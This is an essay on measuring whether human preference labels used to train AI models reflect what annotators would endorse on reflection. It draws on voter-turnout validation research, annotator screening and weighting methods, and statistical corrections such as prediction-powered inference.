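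Extra effort can also cause problems. After learning to calculate regret in one game and then learning the rules of a second, people reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned the simpler calculation. Their labels were no closer to the regret standard than those of untrained people, who already followed it fairly well by intuition. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, slower participants were less consistent. Neither result shows that reflection makes judgements worse. A developer could test whether it helps by randomly assigning annotators to answer at once, after a day, or after a day with new facts, which would separate the effect of time from the effect of information.

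### Revealing a preference or shaping it

An interface that makes labels fit a model better may have taught people to answer as the model expects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their game supports this up to a point, because the researchers set the values and the algorithm often recovered them more successfully. Asking people to judge by a particular standard can change their answers without changing their values, just as asking for a temperature in Celsius changes only the number reported. It can also help whoever interprets the answers make fewer mistakes.

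But the same experiments show that a better fit is not evidence of a truer answer. People moved towards partial return or towards regret depending on what the researchers showed or taught them, and the two standards can favour opposite paths. After training in partial return, people's labels fitted that model better, but the vehicle learned worse from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what such labels can't reveal about the rewards. For example, adding 2 points to every move wouldn't change any comparison between paths of equal length, but the vehicle would then gain a point with each move instead of losing one, and could score more by never finishing.

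The objection is stronger outside a game, where nobody assigns people their values. If a developer asks people comparing advice about leaving a job "Which answer shows better judgement?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?", more of them may choose the cautious answer, and their labels may become more consistent. They may have expressed a view that the first question missed, or picked the answer that sounds wiser, much as non-voters give the answer that sounds more responsible.

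A randomised test could tell these apart. The developer would give each question to half of the annotators. A month later, it would give both groups the same facts, time to think and a neutral question unlike either original. If the new question reveals preferences better than the old one, its labels should match people's later judgements more often, and the two groups' later judgements should be about the same. For instance, the new question's labels might match 80% of the time and the old question's 70%, while 60% of each group later endorses the cautious advice.

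If the labels have become more consistent but still match what people endorse only 70% of the time, the new question hasn't made them better predictors. If 75% of the people who got the new question endorse the cautious advice, compared with 60% of the others, the question has changed what they endorse. The developer would then have produced part of the 80% match by changing the question. The change might still be an improvement, because a good question can make people notice something they had overlooked. To check, the developer could show both groups the strongest case against the cautious advice and see whether the difference between them lasts.

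## Screening people by their answers or by their record

Pollsters decide whose answers to count as well as what to ask, because a better question doesn't help if the person answering is careless, or sincere but wrong about what they will do. Before an election, pollsters want the opinions of people who will vote, but many people who say they will vote don't. AI developers make a similar decision when they choose which annotators to hire and whose labels to keep.

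### Promises to vote

Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared people's predictions of whether they would vote in three elections with Catalist's records of whether they did. They used 29,403 interviews from seven surveys. Six of the surveys drew their samples from voter files, so respondents were already linked to their voting records. This avoids most of the matching problems that affect studies of overreporting.

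| Election | Said they would vote but didn't | Said they wouldn't vote but did | Turnout of everyone interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 13.3% | 54.7% | 84.1% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 54.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 17.3% | 39.5% | 75.1% |

(The published table gives Wisconsin's turnout as 24.9%, but its rows add up to about 75%, so the totals for voters and non-voters seem to have changed places.)

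In 2008, people who said they were "almost certain" to vote voted 86.7% of the time, barely more often than the sample as a whole. Answering no was more informative, but only 201 of 11,025 people did, and more than half of them voted. The New Jersey survey covered only Black and Hispanic registered voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, so its figures describe occasional voters.

Thinking about their past behaviour first didn't help people make better predictions in a Wisconsin survey. Callers asked a random half of the respondents whether they had voted that April before asking about the coming election, and asked everyone else in the opposite order. About 80% remembered April correctly. Predictions were right 80.4% of the time with the reminder and 80.3% without it. In 2008, predictions also didn't become more accurate as election day approached.

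### What past voting adds

The voter file showed whether each person had voted in two earlier elections. Rogers and Aida measured how much of the variation in turnout they could explain with stated intentions, with past voting, and with both. Every model also included age and sex.

| Election | Stated intention | Past voting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
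| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

Past voting was a better predictor than stated intentions in all three elections. Intentions still added a little predictive power, so they are worth asking about even when a pollster has voting records. Most of the variation remained unexplained even with both.

A person's voting record is most clearly useful when it conflicts with what they say. In 2008, 863 people said they were almost certain to vote although they had missed the last two general elections, and 64.8% of them voted. Another 70 people said they wouldn't vote although they had voted in both, and 75.7% of them voted. In Wisconsin, the corresponding figures were 56.3% and 81.8%.

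Stated intentions also give a misleading picture of who votes. In 2008, 58% of actual voters had registered with a party, compared with 42% of non-voters. But among both people who said they would vote and people who said they wouldn't, about 56% had registered with a party. The difference disappeared because people outside the parties were more likely to say they would vote and then not do it. Younger and Black respondents were also more likely to do this. By contrast, people who falsely claim after an election to have voted tend to be strong partisans.

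Researchers without individual records can use official totals instead. Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026), in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*, combine a survey with regional turnout figures and apply the same correction for overreporting to all respondents. For the 2023 Estonian election, this worked about as well as the best existing method. But Rogers and Aida found that some groups break their promises to vote more often than others, and a single correction can't account for that.

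### What callers heard in a yes

Callers can partly tell who will keep a promise to vote. In *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016) studied 4,463 people in New Jersey who had said they would vote, apparently from the same phone campaign that Rogers and Aida analysed. Only 47% did. After each short call, the campaign caller had guessed how likely the person was to vote. People rated 100% likely were nearly twice as likely to vote as those rated 0% likely, of whom 26% voted.

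A second study in Texas had similar results, although only 38% of the people who promised to vote did so. In both studies, the callers' ratings added information beyond the person's age, race, sex and past voting. Research assistants listened to recordings of the Texas calls and found that people who sounded uncertain or paused before answering were less likely to vote, and that callers had given them lower ratings for it. Callers also gave lower ratings to people who sounded nervous, although nervousness was unrelated to whether they voted.

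The ratings were much better for ranking people than for classifying them. A statistical model using the ratings classified 58.5% of the New Jersey promises correctly, but predicting that nobody would vote would have been right for 53%. In Texas, the figures were 64.2% and 62%. The ratings also didn't predict who would vote among those who said no or weren't sure.

Annotators' hesitation also shows in how long they take to answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train reward models that treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. The signal is weak, with a median correlation within annotators of only −0.08, where 0 would mean no relationship. Annotators also might not uphold a strong preference later.

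### Seven questions and a cutoff

Polls that call random phone numbers often can't look up past votes, so pollsters ask about them. In the 1950s and 1960s, Paul Perry of the polling company Gallup developed questions for identifying likely voters. A common version has seven:

- how much thought the person has given to the election
- whether they have ever voted in their precinct
- how closely they follow government and public affairs
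- how often they vote
- how likely they are to vote this time
- whether they voted in the last presidential election
- their chance of voting, on a scale from 1 to 10

Respondents get one point for each answer that suggests they will vote, such as rating their chance of voting at 9 or 10. Young people get one or two extra points because they have had fewer chances to vote, and anyone who says they definitely won't vote scores zero. The pollster then estimates turnout and counts only the highest scorers, up to that share of the sample.

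Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) tested this screen on 2,424 registered voters. Pew interviewed them before and after the 2014 congressional elections and matched them to a voter file. It assumed a turnout of 60%. People who scored 7 made up 48% of the sample, and those who scored 6 made up 15%. To reach 60%, Pew gave everyone with a 7 full weight and everyone with a 6 a weight of 0.8.

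Before the election, Democrats led by 42% to 38% among all these registered voters. In the same interviews, Republicans led by 44% to 41% among those who later voted, the group a perfect screen would have selected. Republicans did better in this group because 73% of their supporters voted, compared with 61% of Democratic supporters. Screening people by their answers to the seven questions produced a tie.

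Of the people who scored 7, 83% voted. But 22% of verified voters had scored 5 or below, and the screen excluded all of them. Pew's figures imply that more than a third of everyone who scored 5 or below voted.

The result also depends on the turnout estimate. If Pew had assumed 50%, the screen would have produced the correct 3-point Republican lead, and at 45% it would have overshot to 5 points. But 63% of the sample had voted, so the 50% estimate would have been wrong even though it produced the correct lead.

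### Counting people by their chance of voting

A cutoff treats everyone below the line as certain to stay at home. Pollsters can instead estimate each person's probability of voting and weight their answer by it. Suppose 60 people each have an 80% chance of voting and split 52% to 48% for the Republicans. Another 40 each have a 30% chance and split 70% to 30% for the Democrats. A cutoff that counts only the 60 likelier voters shows a Republican win. With weighting, the 60 count as 48 expected votes and the 40 count as 12. Republicans get about 28.6 of those 60 expected votes, or 48%, and lose.

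In Pew's test, weights and cutoffs gave the same results when the models used only the seven questions. Adding past votes from the voter file changed the results more. The table shows the lead predicted by several methods, including logistic regression and random forests, two statistical techniques for estimating probabilities. The target was a Republican lead of 3 points.

| Method | Seven questions only | With past votes |
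|---|---|---|
| Points score, cutoff | Tie | Republicans +1 |
| Logistic regression, cutoff | Democrats +2 | Republicans +2 |
| Logistic regression, weights | Democrats +2 | Tie |
| Random forest, cutoff | Republicans +1 | Republicans +6 |
| Random forest, weights | Republicans +1 | Republicans +3 |

Using past votes brought four of the five estimates closer to the target and pushed the fifth well past it. With a sample of this size, hitting the target exactly is partly luck. The statistical models also had an advantage because Pew fitted them to turnout in the same election it used to test them. Pollsters have used the points score in many elections over several decades.

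Pew Research Center points out that a pollster needs an accurate picture of the electorate as a whole and doesn't have to classify every person correctly. Much the same is true of a reward model, which learns from the mix of labels it gets. A few careless annotators may do little harm, but screening can do much more if the people removed want something different from those who stay.

### Hiring annotators who agree with the researchers

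AI developers mostly screen annotators by their answers, because they don't have a voter file. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, researchers hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. In paid training, new annotators learned which summaries the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the lowest performers.

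Such a test selects people who can learn the researchers' standard and apply it. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in an earlier project, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, but with their annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

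Further screening didn't improve the reward models in the summary project. Leaving out labels that annotators had given with low confidence made the models less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The researchers had already dismissed the worst performers, so the original hiring test may still have been useful. They also chose between reward models using labels that they expected to match their own judgement about 80% of the time. A model that scores higher on this measure is better at predicting the researchers' preferences, which may differ from what the annotators or the users would endorse.

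Dropping weak labels can hurt because random errors dilute the information in a set of labels without destroying it. On close comparisons, n labels that are right with probability a are worth roughly

n × (2a − 1)²

labels without errors. Suppose a developer has 7,000 labels that are right 80% of the time, which are worth 2,520 perfect ones. Adding 3,000 labels that are right only 65% of the time lowers the average accuracy to 75.5% but raises the total value to 2,601. If the extra labels were right only 60% of the time, the total would fall to 2,304, and the developer should leave them out.

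A strict test can also fail people over small differences. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of answers. Each group could prefer either answer or call them equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called the answers equal and the other preferred one. If a qualification test counts every mismatch as an error, it will mostly penalise people for disagreeing about whether two answers are equal.

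Developers sometimes screen questions instead of people. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a set of comparisons for testing reward models, researchers removed 15% of the samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, couldn't agree on the better answer. Removing such samples makes sense when each comparison has an explicit criterion, as these did. If the question is how an assistant should discuss abortion, the same rule would remove the cases where people's values differ most.

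### A screen that removes a minority

An agreement test can make labels look much better while removing people whose preferences are sincere and stable. Suppose 100 annotators compare answers to health questions. When two answers are equally accurate, 80 prefer the blunter one and 20 prefer the gentler one, and all of them would stand by that preference on reflection. Their labels match their own views 90% of the time, and the other 10% are mistakes.

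The qualification test has 20 questions. Twelve are about accuracy, and everyone agrees with the researchers on those. The other eight are about tone, and the researchers prefer bluntness. An annotator who likes blunt answers will match the researchers on about 18 questions, or 90%. One who likes gentle answers will match them on about 10.8 of the accuracy questions and 0.8 of the tone questions, or 58% overall. If the pass mark is 75%, nearly everyone who likes blunt answers will pass and almost nobody who likes gentle ones will.

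The screen raises the rate at which two randomly chosen annotators agree on tone questions from 62% to 82%. It also raises the share of labels favouring bluntness from 74% to 90%, so the gap that the reward model learns grows from 1.0 points to 2.2. But labels match what the people who gave them endorse 90% of the time, both before and after the screen. The assistant will now give up more of other qualities for bluntness, because its training data contain almost no one who dislikes bluntness.

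The developer could avoid this by grading people only on the accuracy questions, on which everyone scores about 90%. Asking the same questions twice would also work. People who like gentle answers and people who like blunt ones both repeat their answer 82% of the time, while someone who guesses does so only half the time. In the agreement test, the guesser scores about 50%, which is hard to distinguish from 58% with only 20 questions.

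By Coyne's reasoning, this screen makes sense if the annotators stand in for the researchers. If they are meant to speak for the public, the developer should pick them at random or make sure they are representative.

### Checks on attention and coherence

An attention check is a question that anyone who is reading will get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of failed checks, incomplete pairs of answers or other abnormal behaviour. Passing such a check shows only that someone was reading at that moment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent scores.

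Testing whether people's answers are consistent can exclude many who pass a check of their record. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators gave the probability that they preferred one set of generated images to another, and the probability of the reverse. The two should add up to 1. The researchers excluded anyone whose probabilities added up to more than 1.1, which left 29 of 60 people. All 60 had already met the usual standard for online workers, including approval for more than 98% of their past tasks.

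The measured differences between images grew after this screen, but their direction was already right before it. The people who remained were more certain of their preferences, but larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate. The screen selects people who understand probability, and their taste in images may differ from other people's. This was also a test of generated images, so it can't show whether a reward model would learn better from the 29 than from all 60.

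### Hidden repeats

Developers can test consistency by showing annotators some comparisons again without telling them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that each person sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. If five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 apiece, repeating 5% of them adds only $250 to a $5,000 bill.

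But 20 repeats give only a rough idea of how consistent a person is. Suppose a developer drops anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 14 of the 20. About 9% of annotators whose true consistency is 80% would fail by bad luck, and 25% of those whose true consistency is 60% would pass. Using 100 repeats would reduce both errors considerably but cost five times as much.

A repeat test selects people who don't change their minds, including those who always apply the same crude rule. It may also change the values in the data. In PluriHarms, for example, keeping only the more consistent annotators would have raised the average harm rating, but nobody has shown that the higher ratings are closer to what people endorse.

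Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. The models in the kidney study made fewer errors with steadier participants, but steady people are easier to predict even if their choices are no better as training data.

### Weighting labels by reliability

If developers can estimate how reliable each annotator is, they can weight the labels instead of choosing between keeping and dropping people. In the example with 7,000 better labels and 3,000 weaker ones, the best weights are proportional to 2a − 1, where a is the probability that a label is right. Including the weaker labels with these weights raises the total value from 2,520 to 2,790 if they are right 65% of the time, and to 2,640 if they are right 60% of the time. Weighting is therefore better than either keeping all the labels at equal weight or dropping the weaker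 ones, provided that the errors are random and the developer knows a.

Developers rarely know a, so some methods estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. They give each label a weight w between 0 and 1, so that

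P(label) = ½ + (w − ½) × m

where m is how strongly the model agrees with the label, from −1 to 1. Suppose the model predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, but the annotator picked B. Then m is −0.76. If w is 1, the method trusts the label and considers it a 12% surprise. If w is ½, the probability is 50% and the label has no influence. If w is 0, the method treats the label as a mistake and trains on the opposite choice. Every label starts at 1, and the method lowers the weight only when the model contradicts the label strongly enough.

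To test this, Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and trained a language model on the result. The model's win rate against other answers didn't fall as they reversed more labels, and it was higher than that of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. The method may have found mistakes in the original data. It may also have overridden some people's real but unusual preferences, and a win rate doesn't distinguish the two.

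Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can learn from a single label. Suppose labels are equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and the method already knows the true gap between the two answers. It will still misjudge which labels are reversed at least

1/(1 + exp(gap))

of the time. That is 27% for a gap of 1 point, 12% for a gap of 2 and 2% for a gap of 4. On close calls, where people are least stable, one label can't show whether the annotator slipped.

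Several labels from the same person reveal more. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, gives each annotator a single weight for all their labels. This can reduce the influence of someone who guesses throughout, but it can also penalise a minority. If the developer in the health example measured accuracy by agreement with the researchers, an annotator who likes gentle answers would get only a fifth of the weight of one who likes blunt answers. The lower weight would apply even to the accuracy questions, on which both are equally good.

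### A record of standing by one's ratings

None of these screens uses anything quite like a voting history. The closest equivalent would be a record of how often annotators stand by their earlier ratings after learning more. To build one, a developer could show annotators some of their old comparisons again, with new facts and time to think, and then give more weight to later labels from those who most often kept their choices.

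Nobody seems to have tested whether such a record predicts anything. Hidden repeats come close to testing this, but they give people no new information. Each shopper in Liang and colleagues' experiment did only one task, so none had an earlier record. The eight users of the BITE browser extension rated too few conversations twice for their records to be compared with each other.

Screening annotators by their record may not work as well as screening voters by their past voting. Voting is much the same task every time, while annotators judge everything from computer code to family quarrels. In PluriHarms, consistency depended much more on the theme of the prompt than on the annotator. Someone who reliably upholds their ratings of code might often reverse their ratings of relationship advice. It may be more useful to record how often people in general uphold their ratings for each kind of question.

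A good record can also be misleading. Annotators who get easy comparisons rarely have reason to change their minds, so a developer would have to assign comparisons at random before comparing annotators' records. Annotators may also defend old ratings to protect their record. New annotators have no record, and excluding them would be a mistake. In 2008, almost two thirds of the people who had missed two elections but promised to vote did vote.

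Rogers and Aida's comparison would be a good model for a test. Researchers could ask annotators how confident they are in each new label, and later check which labels the annotators uphold. They could then compare how well confidence alone, the annotator's earlier record alone, and the two together predict which labels are upheld. To avoid the advantage that Pew's statistical models had, researchers should build the record in one period and test it in another, preferably on topics the annotators haven't rated before.

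## Checking a sample of labels against later endorsement

Developers can learn how well labels predict endorsement by following up a random sample of them. They collect ordinary labels from everyone, then later ask the people who gave the sampled labels for a considered judgement, using whichever criterion the developers have chosen. Statisticians call this sample a validation subsample. Developers can use it to estimate two error rates, then use those rates to correct the total for everyone else.

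### Working back from what people said

Suppose every comparison sets a flattering answer against a frank one, and choosing the flattering answer counts as a yes. Some such rule is necessary, because otherwise it is arbitrary which answer is A and which is B. Let q be the share of people who would endorse the flattering answer on reflection. A share a of these endorsers say yes, and so does a share b of everyone else. The total share saying yes, p, is then

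p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The developer knows p from the labels and a and b from the subsample. Solving for q gives

q = (p − b) / (a − b)

The 2008 election survey, in which 84.3% of people said they had voted, is a convenient check. Among recorded voters 99.1% said so, and among recorded non-voters 52.0%, so

(0.843 − 0.520) / (0.991 − 0.520) = 0.686

Recorded turnout was 68.5%, and the small difference is rounding. The match only confirms the algebra, since all the numbers come from the same people. In practice a developer would want to measure a and b once and reuse them elsewhere, which works much less well. With the 1988 rates that Ansolabehere and Hersh list, 0.988 and 0.253, the formula gives a turnout of 80% for the 2008 survey. That is still 12 points too high, so the correction removes only a quarter of the original error.

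The 1988 figures come from a different survey, conducted in person, but rates from the same survey can also go out of date. In 2016, 83.8% of CCES respondents said they had voted. Adjusting this figure with the 2008 CCES rates gives 67.5%, whereas Enamorado and Imai's matching put turnout in the survey close to the official 58.8%.

Suppose 70% of people choose an AI's flattering answer, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. The formula gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, so only half of all people would endorse that answer. Out of 1,000 people, 450 of the 500 endorsers and 250 of the other 500 would choose it, for a total of 700.

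The raw share can overstate or understate endorsement, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out where the error changes direction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With these rates, the raw share overstates endorsement when fewer than 83% of people endorse the flattering answer and understates it when more than 83% do. For example, if everyone endorsed the flattering answer, only 90% would choose it.

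Even after correcting the total, the developer knows only that about 250 of the 700 flattering choices lack endorsement, not which ones. Reversing 200 of the 700 at random would bring the total down to the correct 500, but it would fix only about 71 wrong labels and make about 129 correct ones wrong. The number of wrong labels in the whole set would rise from 300 to about 357.

### Error rates borrowed from another assistant

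Reusing error rates can make the worse of two assistants look better, and developers are most tempted to reuse them when comparing two versions. Suppose people would endorse the old version's flattering answers 50% of the time and the new version's 45% of the time. The new version is also more persuasive, so b has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, while a is 0.9 for both. People therefore choose the old version's flattering answers 65% of the time and the new version's 68% of the time. If the developer applies the old b to both, the formula estimates endorsement at 50% for the old version and 56% for the new one, when the new version's true rate is 45%.

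Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data, where an AI judge graded two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's a − b was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, this shared correction was worse than no correction when the judge was weak and a − b differed enough between the two models.

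Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. This requires follow-ups on both models, so sharing saves less work. Reporting this difference matters even more for preference labels than for test questions, because training an assistant on approvals can raise b.

### When endorsers and non-endorsers choose alike

The formula divides by a − b. If endorsers and non-endorsers are equally likely to choose the flattering answer, the labels contain no information about endorsement and the formula has no solution. If the two rates are merely close, small errors in measuring them become large errors in q. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

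[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + q² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²

where n is the number of labels without a follow-up, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of endorsers and non-endorsers in the subsample. The table applies this to 9,000 ordinary labels and 1,000 follow-ups, when half of people endorse the flattering answer and a is 0.9. The figures are 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| b | Choose the flattering answer | Correction formula | Follow-ups alone | Both, with tuned weights |
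|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | ±3.5 | ±3.1 | ±2.3 |
| 0.5 | 70% | ±6.8 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 |
| 0.8 | 85% | ±23 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 |

As the fourth column shows, a developer who discarded the 9,000 labels and counted how many of the 1,000 people endorsed the answer would get a more precise estimate in every row. Lee and colleagues show that if labels are equally accurate for endorsers and non-endorsers, they must be right more than about 85% of the time for the formula to give a more precise estimate than the follow-ups alone. They tested seven AI judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and none was accurate enough.

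The formula's one advantage is that it stays correct when the share of endorsers differs between the subsample and the rest, as long as a and b are the same in both. A developer might have good reason to believe that a and b are the same for two batches of similar questions put to the same assistant a month apart. There are better methods for a random subsample of a single batch.

### Adding many cheap labels to a few costly ones

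One of them is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023. It starts from the average of the cheap labels and subtracts their average error, as measured in the subsample:

estimate = share choosing the answer in the rest − (share choosing it in the subsample − share endorsing it in the subsample)

Suppose 70% of the 9,000 people choose the flattering answer. In the subsample of 1,000, 71% choose it and 51% later endorse it, so the labels overstate endorsement by 20 points. Subtracting those 20 points from 70% gives an estimate of 50% for everyone, and the developer doesn't need to calculate a or b.

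A later version adds a weight, λ, for how far to trust the labels:

estimate = share endorsing in the subsample + λ × (share choosing in the rest − share choosing in the subsample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.43, which gives 51 + 0.43 × (70 − 71), or 50.6%. The method lowers the estimate slightly because the subsample happened to include slightly too many people who chose flattery, and so probably slightly too many who endorse it.

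The last column of the table shows the gain. When b is 0.5, the 9,000 labels narrow the margin from 3.1 points to 2.8, as much as about 200 extra follow-ups would. The original method, without the weight, would do slightly worse than the follow-ups alone. Cheap labels save a lot of money only if they already match endorsement closely. If they matched it 95% of the time for both groups, the same 9,000 would be worth about 2,700 extra follow-ups.

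Researchers have applied these methods to human feedback, but they used human votes to correct an AI judge's labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) took three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated only a tenth of the votes as known. Their 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 with the tuned method. By the usual calculation, however, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points.

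The judges added so little because they were weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human voters on 68.34% of comparisons in another Arena dataset. Error rates also varied with the models being compared. Chen and colleagues found that a − b for GPT-5.2 was 0.46 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Qwen3-235B, though each figure is based on fewer than 50 votes.

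A developer doesn't have to follow up every label with the same probability. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study platforms that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, and they weight each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that comparison. In the same way, a developer could follow up half of the labels on relationship advice and a tenth of those on recipes, then count each relationship follow-up twice and each recipe follow-up ten times. In simulations, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect judge some random sampling always has to continue, so a developer can't validate labels for a year and then stop.

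Similar corrections exist for training, which needs more than a corrected total. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human comparisons to correct what a model learns from a large set of AI labels, and warns that mixing the two sets generally leaves the bias in place. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators. Its results were competitive with training entirely on human labels, though it used far fewer of them, and it helped most where the AI labels were furthest from human preferences.

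All of this work treats the human vote as the truth. A study of endorsement would instead treat the person's later judgement as the truth and the vote as a substitute that is easier to collect. The mathematics would be the same, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have linked annotators' choices between AI answers to whether they later endorsed those choices, at least not at scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the label, so researchers can't use them to trace the annotators and ask them again.

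In the closest large study of AI advice, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o, rated the conversation and said whether they intended to follow the advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported what they had done. People who had intended to follow the advice were more likely to say they had followed it. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction, though people more often followed advice that had surprised them.

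Like vote validation, this links a person's statement to their later behaviour, but the behaviour is self-reported. In the control group, where people chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem. Some people may say yes to this question easily, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that social desirability or poor memory could affect the answers. Participants also didn't choose between two answers or judge the original one again.

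The best evidence on choices between two things comes from film ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from the recommendation site MovieLens, which asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Those expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. When a member later rated two films differently, their expectations had put the two in the right order 72% of the time.

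The film data also show how non-random follow-up can skew a sample. Members ignored 98.8% of the site's 3 million prompts. Of the 26,020 expectations they gave, only 551, or 2.1%, were followed by a rating at least a day later. People mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, so the data probably miss films that people would have enjoyed despite low expectations. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and the main result held, but reweighting can only correct for differences that the site recorded.

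### A study that could measure it

A study of AI answers could avoid most of these problems with a few thousand people and about a month. Suppose 4,000 people each bring three real requests whose outcomes will be known soon and aren't too serious, such as a small purchase, a day trip, a household repair or a meal for guests. For each request they choose between two answers, which produces 12,000 ordinary labels. They can then use either answer as they like. Because the requests are their own, they can also find out that they asked for the wrong thing.

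The researchers then draw 2,700 people at random, and one comparison from each. Random selection rules out the explanation that only delighted or angry people came back. Everyone gets the same notice at the start that a second question is possible, so any extra care they take affects all the groups equally. The 2,700 people go into three groups of 900, again at random. The last column is invented:

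| Group | When they judge again | New facts from the researchers | Keep their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After three days | None | 80% |
| 2 | After three weeks | None | 76% |
| 3 | After three weeks | A fact sheet on both answers | 68% |

In the first group, 20% of people change their choice within three days, when most have learned nothing new. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this kind of ordinary inconsistency with ten people. Another 4 points appear over three weeks, which includes the effect of whatever people learned by acting on the advice. Only the last 8 points are due to the fact sheet. A developer who had only the third group would wrongly conclude that 32% of labels fail on reflection. If a tenth of each group drops out, the study would usually detect a difference of 6 or 7 points between two groups.

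The fact sheet is needed because people usually experience only one of the two answers. Someone who books the guesthouse that answer A recommended learns about its thin walls, but not about the hotel in answer B. A checker would list what each answer got wrong or left out, without knowing which one the person chose, so the checker couldn't slant the sheet for or against that choice. Giving part of the third group a sheet written by a second checker would show how much the result depends on who picks the facts.

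At the second judgement, people see both answers again in a new random order, with their earlier choice unmarked. This makes it harder for them to repeat or defend that choice out of loyalty, and it stops a habit of picking the left-hand answer from looking like a stable preference. People may still remember which advice they followed, so the researchers could ask at the end whether they remember their first choice and report the results separately for those who don't.

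Three weeks is a compromise between following up too soon and too late. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations but not their psychosocial health over a month. A follow-up on the same afternoon would have detected only the better mood. With a much longer wait, more people would drop out, and the rest would have more time to forget why they had asked.

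Dropout looks manageable, since Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 people for a three-week study that asked most of them for far more than one extra answer. The researchers running this check should still report how much dropout could change the result. If 810 of the 900 people in the third group answer and 567 of them keep their choice, the rate is 70%. Across all 900, it would be 63% if everyone who dropped out had changed their mind and 73% if they had all kept their choice.

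The second judgement will be inconsistent too, which makes a and b look closer together than they are. The researchers could measure this effect by asking some of the third group once more a few days later. They could then estimate a and b separately for answers that are flattering, long or have any other trait they suspect. The tuned method would let them combine the follow-ups with the other labels. They should base the margin of error on the number of people rather than the number of labels.

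Privacy is easier to protect here than in the BITE study, where a related email triggered the second question. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing data on participants' own computers and asked permission to upload only the part between a conversation and the email. A study that follows up on a fixed date needs no browsing data. Checkers will still read the requests, so participants should be able to remove names and withdraw a request later. The researchers should store contact details separately and delete them after the last follow-up. They should also leave out requests about health and relationships at first, although the results then won't apply to the conversations where regret is most serious.

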